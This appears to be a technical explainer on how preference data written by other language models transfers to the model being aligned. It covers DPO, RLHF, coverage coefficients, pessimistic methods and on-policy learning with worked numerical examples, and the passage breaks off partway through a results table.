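# How far preference data from other models transfers to the model being aligned

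## What preference data is and how it comes to be mismatched

Preference data records which of two responses to a prompt a judge liked better. Developers use it late in training, once a language model can write fluently and follow instructions, to steer its answers toward what people want. A preference pair consists of a prompt and two responses, one labelled "chosen" and the other "rejected". The judge can be a person or another language model.

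Often neither response in a labelled pair came from the model that a developer now wants to train. For example, a team with a new model to align may already have several hundred thousand labelled pairs, with some responses written by its previous model and the rest by competitors' models. The labels were expensive and the team trusts them. But the new model would have answered most of the prompts differently, and it isn't obvious how much it can learn from labels on responses it would never give.

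Collecting new preference data is expensive. In his textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert estimates that a smaller contract for human labels costs around half a million dollars, with the data delivered over about six weeks. He writes that many new teams skip human labelling altogether and make do with labels from AI judges or ready-made scoring models.

### From labelled pairs to a trained model

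A language model writes a response one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and at each step it gives every possible next token a probability. Multiplying those probabilities along a response gives the probability of the whole text:

$$\pi(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ the response, and $y_{<t}$ the tokens written so far. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) use this formula in *Large Language Model Post-Training* to treat a model as a policy, the reinforcement-learning term for a rule that assigns probabilities to actions. Any two models are then policies over the same possible texts. The target model is the one being aligned, and the source model is the one that wrote the stored responses.

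Learning from comparisons takes some assumption about how judges make them. The usual choice is the Bradley-Terry model of 1952. It supposes that every response has a hidden score $r$, its reward, and that the judge picks the higher-scoring response more reliably as the gap widens:

$$P(\text{first response wins}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_1 - r_2)}} = \sigma(r_1 - r_2)$$

Here $r_1$ and $r_2$ are the rewards of the two responses, and the function $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. If the rewards are equal, the judge picks each response half the time. If they differ by 1, the judge picks the better response 73% of the time, and if they differ by 2, 88% of the time. Only the difference matters, so adding ten points to both rewards doesn't change these percentages. Labels in practice are also only relative. Lambert points out that a chosen answer is only better than the alternative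 shown, and both can be wrong.

One way to use the pairs is to train a reward model $r_\phi$, which gives any response a score, by minimising

$$\mathcal{L}_R = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)\big]$$

where $\mathcal{D}$ is the dataset, $y_w$ the chosen response and $y_l$ the rejected one. In words: adjust the scores until the recorded choices look as probable as possible. The developer then trains the target model to write high-scoring responses, with a penalty for straying from where it started:

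$$\max_{\pi_\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D},\,y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

The target model is $\pi_\theta$, and the reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the target from before this stage. The KL divergence measures how far the target's distribution is from the reference model's, and $\beta$ sets how heavily that distance is penalized. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives two reasons for the penalty. It keeps the target near responses on which the reward model is accurate, and it stops the target from collapsing onto a single high-scoring answer. Training a reward model and then applying reinforcement learning is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

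Rafailov and colleagues found a shortcut. The penalised objective has an exact solution: take the reference model's probability for each response, multiply it by $e^{r/\beta}$, and rescale so that the total is one. Read backwards, that relation turns the best policy into a reward. A response's reward equals $\beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ plus a term that depends only on the prompt. Since Bradley-Terry looks only at the gap between two responses to the same prompt, the extra term cancels, and the target model can serve as its own reward model. The result is direct preference optimization (DPO), which minimises

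$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\big[\log \sigma(s_w - s_l)\big], \qquad s_i = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_i \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_i \mid x)}$$

Here $s_w$ and $s_l$ are the implied rewards of the chosen and the rejected response. The loss falls as the target model's preference for the chosen response over the rejected one grows relative to the reference model's. Each update pushes the probability of the chosen response up and that of the rejected one down, most strongly on pairs that the model currently ranks wrongly. DPO needs no separate reward model and no sampling during training, and Lambert, in *Lecture 6*, implements its core in four lines of code. He also notes that, because the loss depends only on the gap between the two rewards, it can fall while the chosen response becomes *less* likely, as long as the likelihood of the rejected one drops faster.

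The drawback of this convenience is that training no longer uses the target model's own responses by default. The penalised objective averages over $y\sim\pi_\theta$, responses that the target model writes, while the DPO loss averages over the responses in $\mathcal{D}$, whatever their source. *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data* (Tajwar, Singh and colleagues, 2024) notes that the training methods would all reach the same best policy given full data coverage and infinite computation, but no real project has either.

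### Where the mismatch comes from

In the original DPO recipe, the developer samples both responses from the reference model, collects labels and trains, so there is little mismatch at the start. But Rafailov and colleagues expected practitioners to prefer public datasets. For cases where the model that generated the responses is unavailable, they proposed first fine-tuning the starting model on the chosen responses, so that it begins closer to the data.

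UltraFeedback, the best-known public preference dataset, shows how much the models that wrote the responses can differ from the model being aligned. *UltraFeedback* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2023) gathered 63,967 prompts and had four models answer each one, drawn at random from a pool of 17 that ranged from GPT-4 and Bard to small open models such as Alpaca-7B. GPT-4 then scored the 255,864 responses for truthfulness, honesty, helpfulness and how well they followed instructions. Users of the dataset turn those scores into pairs, for instance by matching the top-rated response with a random lower-rated one. The resulting preference data comes from a mixture of 2023-era models, but it is still used to train newer ones. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) counts UltraFeedback among five widely used open DPO datasets and trains versions of Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 on it, both newer than any model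 in the pool.

Some developers deliberately use other companies' models to generate preference data. *Olmo 3* (2025) reports that in much of the preference data for the open model Olmo 3, the chosen responses came from Qwen3 32B, a fairly large model from Alibaba, and the rejected ones came from the much smaller Qwen3 0.6B. For some conversations, the chosen responses came from GPT-4o and the rejected ones from GPT-3.5. The developers are betting that a clear gap in quality between the two responses matters more than which models wrote them.

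A team's own archived preference data can also be mismatched, because the responses come from older checkpoints (saved versions of a model from earlier in training). Even if there is no mismatch at the start, it grows during training. In *Direct Language Model Alignment from Online AI Feedback*, Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2024) distinguish an initial shift, present when another model wrote the data, from a gradual shift, which appears as training moves the target model away from its starting point. To test for the initial shift, they compared the probabilities GPT-2 Large assigned to its own summaries and to similar summaries from Google's PaLM 2 S. It assigned far lower probabilities to the PaLM summaries. Those two models are very different, though, and the shift is presumably smaller between a model and its immediate predecessor.

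### What "online" and "on-policy" leave unclear

Papers on this subject use the terms online/offline and on-policy/off-policy loosely enough to cause confusion. For Zhao and colleagues, online versus offline concerns whether fresh data keeps arriving during training or the dataset is fixed, while on-policy versus off-policy concerns who produced the responses. They treat the source of the feedback as a separate matter. So there are three facts to establish about any dataset: who wrote the responses, when they were written, and who labelled them.

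Usage varies most for "on-policy". Guo and colleagues reserve it for pairs in which the target model, at the current training step, wrote both responses. Pairs that the target wrote before training are therefore off-policy after the first update. Lambert describes a looser convention that includes data from the current family of models. *Tulu 3* (2024), discussing an earlier open model, calls a mix "strictly on-policy" when one response in each pair comes from the model about to be trained and the other from a different model. *P$^2$-DPO* (2026) counts any response to which the reference model gives a non-trivial probability, regardless of which model wrote it. The same dataset can therefore be on-policy in one paper and off-policy in another. The narrow definition, which counts only data sampled from the target model in its current state, is the least ambiguous.

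Preference labels can change while the responses stay the same. In *Is On-Policy Data Always the Best Choice*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2025) kept UltraFeedback's responses but replaced GPT-4's labels with those of PairRM, a model built to compare responses. They also used PairRM to label the target models' own samples, a control that many comparisons of old and new data lack, so that a difference in results would reflect the responses and not a change of judge.

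| Set-up | Who wrote the responses | When | Who labelled them |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback, reused on a new model | Models from a pool of 17 | Before training | GPT-4 |
| UltraFeedback as Sun and colleagues relabelled it | Models from a pool of 17 | Before training | PairRM |
| Qwen3 pairs in *Olmo 3* | Qwen3 32B and Qwen3 0.6B | Before training | Nobody; the larger model's response counts as chosen |
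| Half-and-half pairs in *Tulu 3* | The target's starting checkpoint and other models | Before training | A strong language model |
| RLHF with a fixed reward model | The target model | During training | A reward model trained on earlier pairs |
| Online feedback in Guo and colleagues | The target model | During training | PaLM 2-L, a large language model |

In the RLHF row, the responses are new, but the reward model that scores them learned from stored pairs. Tajwar and colleagues classify the method as a form of offline learning for this reason. Scoring new responses this way moves the mismatch from the target model's training data to the reward model's.

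### Two senses of transfer

Whether old labels "transfer" to a new model can mean two things. The first is whether the labels are still correct, meaning that the chosen response is still better than the rejected one. They almost always are, at least by the judge's standards at the time, because the two texts haven't changed and their relative quality doesn't depend on which model is being trained. The second is whether training on the labels improves what the target model writes. This depends heavily on the target model, and training can fail to help even when every label is correct.

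In *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) compared two ways of using the same stored preference pairs. They trained some policies directly on the pairs. For others, they used the pairs to train a preference model, which then judged the policy's own fresh samples. Both methods used the same loss function. On four public datasets, covering summarisation, helpfulness, harmlessness and open chat, the policies trained directly on the pairs became better at identifying the chosen response but wrote worse responses. Across experiments, accuracy at classifying pairs correlated little with response quality. The models were not state of the art even in 2024, so the size of the gap may not carry over to current ones. Still, checking that a trained model ranks the old pairs correctly is not enough to show that the transfer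 succeeded.

Correct preference labels can do little for a model when the pairs leave out the best responses. Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, prove an extreme case: if the process that generated the pairs could never have produced some excellent response, a DPO update leaves that response's probability unchanged. This result is idealised, because all responses in a real network share the same parameters, so training on one pair shifts the probabilities of many other responses, sometimes helpfully. Even then, the loss does not directly target the missing response. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) advises against DPO when the dataset covers the possible answers poorly.

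### An example with four responses

To illustrate the mismatch, suppose a prompt has only four possible responses, A to D, and we know the true quality of each.

| Response | Probability under the source model | Probability under the target model | True quality | Importance weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.5 | 1/6 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.6 | 2/3 |
| C | 0.09 | 0.30 | 0.7 | 10/3 |
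| D | 0.01 | 0.40 | 0.9 | 40 |

The average quality of a model's writing is the sum of each quality multiplied by its probability. For the source model, that is 0.60 × 0.5 + 0.30 × 0.6 + 0.09 × 0.7 + 0.01 × 0.9 = 0.552. For the target model, it is 0.74. The target already writes better, as a newer model usually would.

Suppose the source model writes both responses of every pair independently, and a perfect judge labels every pair correctly. About 36% of the pairs will compare A with B (2 × 0.60 × 0.30), and fewer than two in a thousand will compare C with D. If training on the A–B pairs moves all of the target model's probability from A to B, the target's average quality rises from 0.74 to 0.75. Moving its probability from C to D would have raised the average to 0.80, but the dataset contains very few C–D pairs. If the target model had written the pairs, 24% of them would have compared C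 with D.

The toy case treats the four responses as unrelated, which makes transfer look harder than it is in practice. If B beats A for a reason that also separates D from C, such as answering the question in the first sentence, a real model might learn the general habit from the A–B pairs alone. Much of the disagreement over old preference data is about how often this happens.

The last column holds the importance weight, a response's probability under the target model divided by its propensity, which is the probability with which the source model produced it:

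$$w(x,y) = \frac{\pi_{\text{target}}(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{source}}(y \mid x)}$$

Each response's weight is how often the target model writes it divided by how often the source model does. A logged A should count for a sixth of a response, since the source model writes A six times as often as the target does, while a logged D should count for forty. Averaging quality over the source model's responses with these weights gives the target's 0.74 without new samples, and engineers in advertising and search have built a family of estimators on that fact. The weight of 40 is a problem because D turns up only about once in a hundred responses from the source model, and that one record carries about 40% of the total weight.

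## Measuring how well the data covers the model's own responses

With only four possible responses, it is easy to see that D, the best one, hardly ever appears in the old data. A real prompt has far too many possible responses to list in a table. But the target model can compute the probability of any text, including text that another model wrote, which gives a developer a first check that takes little compute before training on old pairs.

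### Scoring old and new responses with the target model

The check starts with a sample of the dataset's prompts, which the target model answers afresh. The developer then runs the logged responses and the new ones through the target model and records the average log-probability per token for each:

$$\ell(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi_{\text{target}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Dividing by $T$, the number of tokens, keeps responses from seeming unlike the model's own merely because they are long. Engineers often report perplexity, $e^{-\ell}$, instead. A perplexity of 5 means that the model's average uncertainty per token was the same as in a choice among five equally likely tokens.

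If the logged responses score well below the target model's own responses, the target would rarely have written them. Plotting chosen and rejected responses separately helps, since different models may have written them, as in Olmo 3's data. The target's own responses should be sampled from its unmodified probabilities, because chat products often use settings that favour likely tokens, which would raise these responses' scores and exaggerate the gap.

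Some developers use these scores to filter data. The survey *LLM Post-Training* (2025) describes dropping responses by perplexity to keep DPO data close to the model's own distribution. *P$^2$-DPO* gives a reason to filter strictly: if the reference model would never write a chosen response, the response's implied reward grows without bound and the training signal vanishes. This argument does not hold at the start of DPO training, when the target and reference models are identical. The ratio of their probabilities is then one for every response, however unlikely, so the first updates have their full strength.

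A response with a low score can still be useful. In *InCo-DPO* (2025), a lightly trained Mistral model learned more from another model's better responses than from its own, but Llama 3 and Gemma 2 models with more training did not.

The average log-probability can also hide gaps in the data. In the four-response example, treating each response as a single token, the source model's responses average −1.98 under the target model, and the target's own average −1.28. The difference correctly indicates a mismatch, but it doesn't show that D is the response in short supply. If a source model wrote only C, its responses would average −1.20, slightly better than the target's own, even though the data would contain nothing about D. *The Coverage Principle* (2025) reports that average prediction loss in pretrained models can similarly fail to track how often at least one of many attempts succeeds.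 A measure of whether the model gives enough probability to rare, good responses does track this success rate.

Small differences per token also add up. If the source model gives a 300-token response 0.1 more log-probability per token than the target model does, the whole response is $e^{30}$, or about ten trillion, times as likely under the source model. A developer needs both models' probabilities to calculate that ratio, and public datasets seldom include the source model's.

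The mismatch can grow during training, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) also notes, so a developer should repeat the check on samples from later checkpoints.

### Coverage as a worst-case ratio

Theorists ask a stricter question than whether old responses look familiar. They ask whether the data contains enough of every response that some other policy might give. The usual measure is the largest ratio between the two probabilities:

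$$C = \max_{x,\,y}\ \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{source}}(y \mid x)}$$

Researchers call this a coverage or concentrability coefficient. A coefficient of 1 means the two policies are identical, and larger values mean worse coverage. For the target model in the four-response example, $C$ is 40, the importance weight of D.

The coefficient limits how much larger a reward model's mean squared error can be on the target model's responses than on the source model's. Suppose a reward model scores A, B and C perfectly but is off by 0.5 on D. Its mean squared error is only 0.01 × 0.25 = 0.0025 on the source model's responses. On the target model's responses, it is 0.40 × 0.25 = 0.1, which is 40 times as large and the biggest increase that any pattern of errors could produce.

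Some papers average the ratio over the new policy's responses instead of taking the maximum. The average here is 17.15, and it also governs the variance of weighted estimates. Either way, the answer depends heavily on which policy the data has to cover:

| Policy that the source model's data must cover | Largest probability ratio |
|---|---|
| The target model as it stands | 40 |
| Every possible policy | 100 |
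| The best policy, which always writes D | 100 |
| The best policy if B were the best response | 3.3 |

Covering every policy includes covering one that always writes D. The source model writes D only 1% of the time, so this requirement stays at 100 whichever response is best. Covering only the best policy can be far easier. If B were best, the source model already writes it 30% of the time, and the shortage of D would do no harm provided that training didn't wrongly rate D very highly.

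### Why DPO needs the stronger kind of coverage

That proviso is a problem for DPO. Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024) proved in *The Importance of Online Data* that offline contrastive methods, which train directly on stored pairs, need data that covers every policy. The proof is for DPO and a close relative, IPO, and assumes that the reference model wrote the pairs.

Their counterexample has three responses, of which the reference model can generate only the first two. Suppose the rewards DPO learns for those two are each only 0.01 too low, and $\beta$ is 0.1. Each response then gets $e^{-0.01/0.1}$, or about 90.5%, of its ideal probability. Probabilities must sum to one, so the remaining 9.5% goes to the third response, which could be gibberish. No preference pair contains that response, so the DPO loss doesn't penalise this. The KL divergence from the reference model is now infinite, so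 the penalised objective that DPO is meant to maximise is minus infinity.

The same paper proves that covering every policy is also *sufficient*. The shortfall from the best policy is then at most proportional to $C$ times the root-mean-square error of the learned rewards. But this guarantee is weak for whole texts. Some response must have a probability no higher than one divided by the number of possible responses, so $C$ is at least that number. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about $10^{94}$ texts of 20 tokens.

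RLHF needs less coverage than DPO, even when its reward model was trained on the same preference pairs, because its KL penalty applies to the target model's own responses. If the reward model's scores are bounded, this penalty keeps the target within a known KL divergence of the reference model, so the data only has to cover policies within that distance. Song and colleagues therefore propose adding a KL penalty, computed on fresh unlabelled samples, to the DPO loss. On a summarisation task with a 2.8-billion-parameter model, this raised the win rate from 44.4% to 50.5% and cut the KL divergence from 69 to 49.

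RLHF still needs the data to cover a neighbourhood of policies larger than the best policy alone. Song and colleagues conjectured that covering only the best policy is not enough for ordinary RLHF, because the KL divergence between two policies can be modest even when their probability ratio on a rare response is enormous.

### Getting by with coverage of the best policy

Later work found methods that only need the data to cover the best policy, a condition called single-policy concentrability. These methods rely on pessimism, which means they lower their estimates where data is scarce, typically by subtracting a penalty proportional to $1/\sqrt{N}$, where $N$ is the number of times a response appears. In a thousand records from the source model, A would appear about 600 times and D about 10, so the penalty on D would be nearly eight times as large. The policy therefore moves towards a response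 with few records only if its estimate before the penalty is very high.

*Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2024) builds pessimism into DPO with a one-line change. It replaces the log-ratio $\log z$ in the loss, where $z = \pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}}$, with $z + \log z$. This adds a chi-squared penalty, which grows with the average probability ratio, to the usual KL penalty. For a response to become 40 times as likely as under the reference model, DPO requires an implied reward only $3.7\beta$ above that of a response whose probability is unchanged, while the new loss requires $42.7\beta$.

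The difference matters most when the penalty is weak. If rewards range from 0 to $R$, the best KL-penalised policy can multiply a response's probability by up to about $e^{R/\beta}$, which is roughly 22,000 when $R = 1$ and $\beta = 0.1$. Adding the chi-squared penalty lowers the limit to the order of $1 + R/\beta$, or 11 for the same values. Huang and colleagues prove that, with this added penalty, about $C/\varepsilon^2$ pairs are enough to come within $\varepsilon$ of the best policy's reward, where $C$ is the average ratio for that policy alone.

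This result requires that the reference model wrote the pairs, that the judge follows the Bradley-Terry model, and that the developer chooses $\beta$ to suit a coverage level that is normally unknown. The bound also contains a constant that grows exponentially with the range of rewards. For judges whose preferences can be circular (A over B, B over C, C over A), the paper proves that data covering only the best policy isn't enough for any method.

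KL-penalised learning can also work with this weaker coverage if pessimism comes from a source other than the penalty. *Towards a Sharp Analysis of Offline Policy Learning for f-Divergence-Regularized Contextual Bandits* (Zhao, Ji and colleagues, 2025) shows that coverage of the best policy is necessary and sufficient for fast learning, meaning a sample size that grows as $1/\varepsilon$ instead of $1/\varepsilon^2$. The faster rate is possible because the objective includes the KL penalty, which makes it curved around its maximum, so a small error in the policy lowers the objective only in proportion to the square of that error.

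They also found that, with a chi-squared penalty, the rate no longer depends on coverage. A strong enough penalty keeps even the best policy close to the reference model, so the data has little left to cover. This makes the goal easier, but it does not make the data more informative about distant responses.

*On the Optimal Sample Complexity of Offline Multi-Armed Bandits with KL Regularization* (Ji, Di and colleagues, 2026) closed most of the remaining gap between the upper and lower bounds on the amount of data needed, for problems with a finite list of unrelated responses. When the KL penalty is weak, the amount of data needed returns to the slower $C/\varepsilon^2$ rate.

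Pessimism matters in these results. *Offline KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Transitions* (Liu, 2026) constructs a case in which the data covers the best policy well, but a learner that takes its estimates at face value still fails badly because a few of the many rarely seen options look good by luck. A pessimistic learner succeeds on the same data. This supports Song and colleagues' conjecture, though for observed numerical rewards rather than preference labels. Standard DPO doesn't include this pessimism, so a developer who uses it can't rely on the weaker condition.

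Most of these theorems also assume that the reference model generated the data, which is false when a team reuses another model's pairs. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) is an exception. Its pessimistic variant of DPO allows for an unknown source, and the bound depends on how well that source covers the best policy.

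### Measuring coverage in features instead of texts

Probability ratios, like the four-response example, treat every text as unrelated to every other, even when two answers differ only by a comma. Zhao, Ji and colleagues (2026) explain in *Fast Rates for Offline Contextual Bandits with Forward-KL Regularization under Single-Policy Concentrability* why the ratio can make coverage look worse than it is. A learner can estimate the reward of a rarely logged response well if a similar response is common in the data and every plausible reward function scores the two alike.

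Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, make this precise by describing each response with a list of numbers, its features $\phi(x,y)$. Training can only make features more or less attractive:

$$\pi_\theta(y \mid x) \propto \pi_0(y \mid x)\, e^{\theta \cdot \phi(x,y)}$$

Here $\pi_0$ is the starting policy and $\theta$ holds one weight per feature. Papers call these linear softmax policies. Coverage now depends on how much the features vary. If $V(\pi)$ is the covariance matrix of the features in a policy's responses, the data covers the best policy $\pi^*$ with the smallest $C$ for which

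$$V(\pi^*) \preceq C \cdot V(\pi_{\text{source}})$$

In words, the best policy's responses may vary at most $C$ times as much as the logged responses along every combination of features. Variation matters because comparing two responses gives no information about a feature that has the same value in both.

Suppose the only feature that matters is whether a response answers the question in its first sentence. The source model does this half the time, a variance of 0.25, and the best policy does it 90% of the time, a variance of 0.09. Then $C$ is 0.36, which is excellent coverage, even if the two policies never produce the same text. But if the source model never cites evidence and the best policy sometimes does, the logged variance in that feature is zero and $C$ is infinite, no matter how many more pairs are collected from the same source.

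Song and colleagues simulated preference learning with and without features shared between responses. In the first simulation, they created 100 responses described by 16 shared features and generated 10,000 labelled pairs from the first 50, which did not include the best response. Both DPO and RLHF made the best response more likely and the preferred responses in the data less likely. In the second simulation, which used 500 unrelated responses, DPO raised the total probability of the unseen responses, regardless of whether they were good.

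For a real language model, nobody knows the right features in advance. A developer could use the target model's internal representations instead, estimate their covariance from the logged responses, and flag new samples that lie in directions where the logged ones barely vary. The formula is standard for linear models, and approximations exist for neural networks. The method's weakness is that it depends on the choice of representation. If the representation captures topic but not honesty, the estimate would show good coverage even when the dataset has no useful comparisons about honesty.

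### Why fresh pairs improve their own coverage

Kim and colleagues then compare a learner limited to pairs from the starting policy with one that collects new pairs as it goes. They prove that, in the worst case, any method limited to the starting policy's pairs needs at least on the order of $C/\varepsilon^2$ of them to bring the weights $\theta$ within $\varepsilon$ of their best values. The factor $1/\varepsilon^2$ arises because labels are noisy, and averaging the noise down to a precision of $\varepsilon$ takes about that many informative comparisons. The factor $C$ arises because only about one pair in $C$ is informative when coverage is poor.

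The second learner uses on-policy DPO. It samples pairs from the current policy, gets them labelled, applies DPO and repeats. Let $r_k$ be the distance of the weights from their best values before round $k$, and $C(r_k)$ the worst coverage that any policy within that distance could have. With $n$ pairs per round and the constants gathered into $c$, the distance after the round is at most about

$$r_{k+1} \approx \sqrt{\frac{c}{n}\, C(r_k)}$$

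A policy closer to the best one writes responses more like the best policy's, so $C(r_k)$ falls as $r_k$ shrinks. Better coverage makes the next batch more informative, which brings the policy closer still. To see the effect in numbers, take the paper's most cautious bound on coverage, $C(r) = e^{2r}$, start at a coverage of 40 and choose a batch size for which $c/n$ is 0.01:

| Round | Distance before | Coverage | Distance after |
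|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.84 | 40 | 0.63 |
| 2 | 0.63 | 3.5 | 0.19 |
| 3 | 0.19 | 1.5 | 0.12 |
| 4 | 0.12 | 1.3 | 0.11 |

By the same formula, pooling three batches from the starting policy would leave the distance at 0.37, three times the distance after three fresh batches. In the table, the distance stops shrinking near 0.11 because a batch of fixed size leaves some noise however good its coverage. The first batch also has to be large enough. With a tenth as many pairs per round, the bound after round 1 would be 2.0, no better than the starting point.

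The paper's full result for on-policy DPO gives the total number of pairs as the larger of $C \ln(R/\varepsilon)$ and $R^2/\varepsilon^2$, where $R$ limits how far the best weights can be from the starting weights. With $C = 40$, $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and $R$ at least 1, and ignoring constants, the on-policy learner needs at least 10,000 pairs, while the offline learner needs 40 × 10,000 = 400,000. The saving is therefore at most about 40-fold, which is still large. The paper's introduction gives the on-policy total as $C \ln(1/\varepsilon)$, which is only 40 × 4.6, or about 184 pairs, and so overstates the saving. The full result suggests that both learners must average out the noise in the labels, but that poor coverage multiplies the number of pairs needed for this only for the offline learner.

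These rates don't tell us how many labels are needed, because the constants include the number of features and can be large. The theorem also assumes that labels follow the Bradley-Terry model, that the judge is the one whose preferences matter, that the policy is linear softmax and can represent the best policy, and that each batch is large enough. Real networks, by contrast, learn new features during training. The mechanism seems likely to hold without these simplifications, but the 40-fold figure may not.

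Kim and colleagues also analyse another way to improve coverage, in which half the pairs come from the current policy and half from a fixed distribution designed to spread evenly over the features. With enough pairs per round, this method needs only two rounds and doesn't depend on the starting policy's coverage. The developer can build the fixed half before training begins, so a stored dataset can be very valuable if someone chose its responses for variety. Few existing datasets were built that way.

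The lower bound for offline learners assumes that the starting policy generated the pairs. Kim and colleagues remark that if another language model generated them, that model's coverage should replace the starting policy's in the bound. Coverage can then be better or worse. In the four-response example, the source model covers the policy that always writes D with a ratio of 100, while the target model's own samples have a ratio of 2.5. But a stronger source model that wrote D 80% of the time would have a ratio of only 1.25, so its old pairs would cover the best policy better than fresh pairs from the target.

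## Training directly on pairs written by other models

The simplest way to use an old preference dataset is to run DPO on it unchanged. The effect on the target model depends on how DPO updates handle responses that the model would rarely write.

For one pair, the loss is $-\log\sigma(s_w - s_l)$. The derivative of $-\log\sigma(u)$ is $-\sigma(-u)$, and because the reference model stays frozen, each implied reward depends on the target model's parameters only through $\beta\log\pi_\theta$. The chain rule then gives the gradient:

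$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L} = -\beta\,\sigma(s_l - s_w)\,\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x) - \nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\big]$$

Training moves the parameters the opposite way. The factor $\sigma(s_l - s_w)$ scales the update. It is one half for every pair at the start and shrinks as training separates the two responses. A pair that the target model would almost never write therefore starts with the same factor as a pair it writes often.

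### What the update does to a rare pair

Suppose the model is a table with one adjustable number, a logit, for each response, and that probabilities are proportional to $e^{\text{logit}}$. Then the gradient of a response's log-probability is a vector with 1 for that response and 0 for the others, minus the vector of all the probabilities. DPO subtracts the rejected response's gradient from the chosen one's, so the probabilities cancel. Each update therefore raises the chosen logit, lowers the rejected logit by the same amount and leaves the others unchanged.

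In this example, four responses, P to S, have probabilities 0.90, 0.08, 0.015 and 0.005. Training on a pair in which R beat S raises R's logit by 1 and lowers S's by 1. The last column is for a pair in which Q beat P, so Q's logit rises by 1 and P's falls by 1.

| Response | Before | After training on R over S | After training on Q over P |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.90 | 0.880 | 0.582 |
| Q | 0.08 | 0.078 | 0.382 |
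| R | 0.015 | 0.040 | 0.026 |
| S | 0.005 | 0.002 | 0.009 |

The training succeeded as measured by the loss, since R went from three times as likely as S to 22 times as likely. But R's probability rises only to about 0.040, and the model still answers P 88% of the time, so a user would hardly notice the change. The same push on two responses that the model does write raises the probability of Q from 8% to 38%.

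More passes over the R–S pair would raise the probability of R further, but the gain would apply only to that exact text in reply to that exact prompt. Old pairs can help much only if training on one response also changes the probabilities of others.

In a neural network it does, because all responses share parameters. To first order, one update with learning rate $\eta$ changes the log-probability of some other response $y'$ by

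$$\Delta\log\pi_\theta(y') \approx \eta\,\beta\,\sigma(s_l - s_w)\,\big[k(y', y_w) - k(y', y_l)\big]$$

where $k(a,b)$ is the dot product of the gradients of $\log\pi_\theta(a)$ and $\log\pi_\theta(b)$. It is large when the same parameter changes would make both responses likelier. So a response that appears nowhere in the data becomes more likely if, to the model, it resembles the chosen response more than the rejected one. Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, work out a token-by-token version of this formula and measure the resemblances in small models. To those models, all of ChatGPT's responses looked very similar to one another, however different their content. Resemblance evidently includes writing style, so a dataset whose chosen responses mostly come from one model may teach that model's style along with its merits.

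### Learning from two weak responses

*The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Geng, Ivison and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence that useful generalisation happens. It proposes that a model can improve by learning the difference in quality between two responses (the delta), even when neither is better than what the model already writes. Imitating the chosen response would then do nothing or cause harm, while preference training on the pair would take the model beyond the chosen response's quality.

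They began with a pilot. From UltraFeedback they removed every response by a model rated close to or above Llama 3.2 3B on Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard based on users' votes. They then trained two Llama models on what was left, once with DPO and once with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains a model to imitate given responses, here the chosen ones. The scores are averages over eight benchmarks:

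| Target model | Before | SFT on chosen responses | DPO on pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 57.8 | 54.0 | 59.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 63.9 | 56.1 | 64.5 |

The gains from DPO are small, but SFT did much worse. Training the 8B model to imitate the weak responses with SFT lowered its score by almost eight points, while using the same responses as the preferred ones in DPO pairs raised it slightly.

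A second experiment used a countable quality, the number of bold section headings in a response. Before training, Llama 3.2 3B averaged 5.9 headings per response.

| Training | Headings per response afterwards |
|---|---|
| SFT on responses with 3 headings | 4.4 |
| DPO, 3 headings over 2 | 81.1 |
| DPO, 2 headings over 3 | 1.1 |
| DPO, 3 headings over 3 | 6.1 |

The reversed pairs and the pairs with no difference serve as controls, and they rule out that any DPO training adds headings. The model learned to use more headings from texts that had fewer than its own, but it overdid this and turned nearly every word into a heading. The pairs showed which way to change but not how far, which is harmless when the change is toward more correct answers and less so when it is toward longer or more agreeable ones.

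Geng and colleagues then tested general quality. They had Llama 3.1 8B answer 50,000 prompts, paired each answer with one from a 3B Llama model, and trained the 8B model to prefer its own. Its average score rose from 63.9 to 64.3. In the control runs, the average fell to 62.7 after SFT on the model's own answers and to 63.2 after DPO on reversed pairs. The 0.4-point gain is small, but the drops in the controls make it more credible.

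Their full-scale test started from the supervised checkpoint of Tülu 3 8B. Tülu 3's developers had continued from there with DPO on responses from many models, including 70B ones, with GPT-4o as the judge. Geng and colleagues kept the prompts and replaced everything else. Qwen 2.5 3B wrote every chosen response, Qwen 2.5 1.5B wrote every rejected one, and no judge looked at either. This avoided about $10,000 in labelling costs and took about 6% of the computation for generating responses. The averages here cover eleven benchmarks:

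| Pairs used for DPO | Average score of the chosen model itself | Target model afterwards |
|---|---|---|
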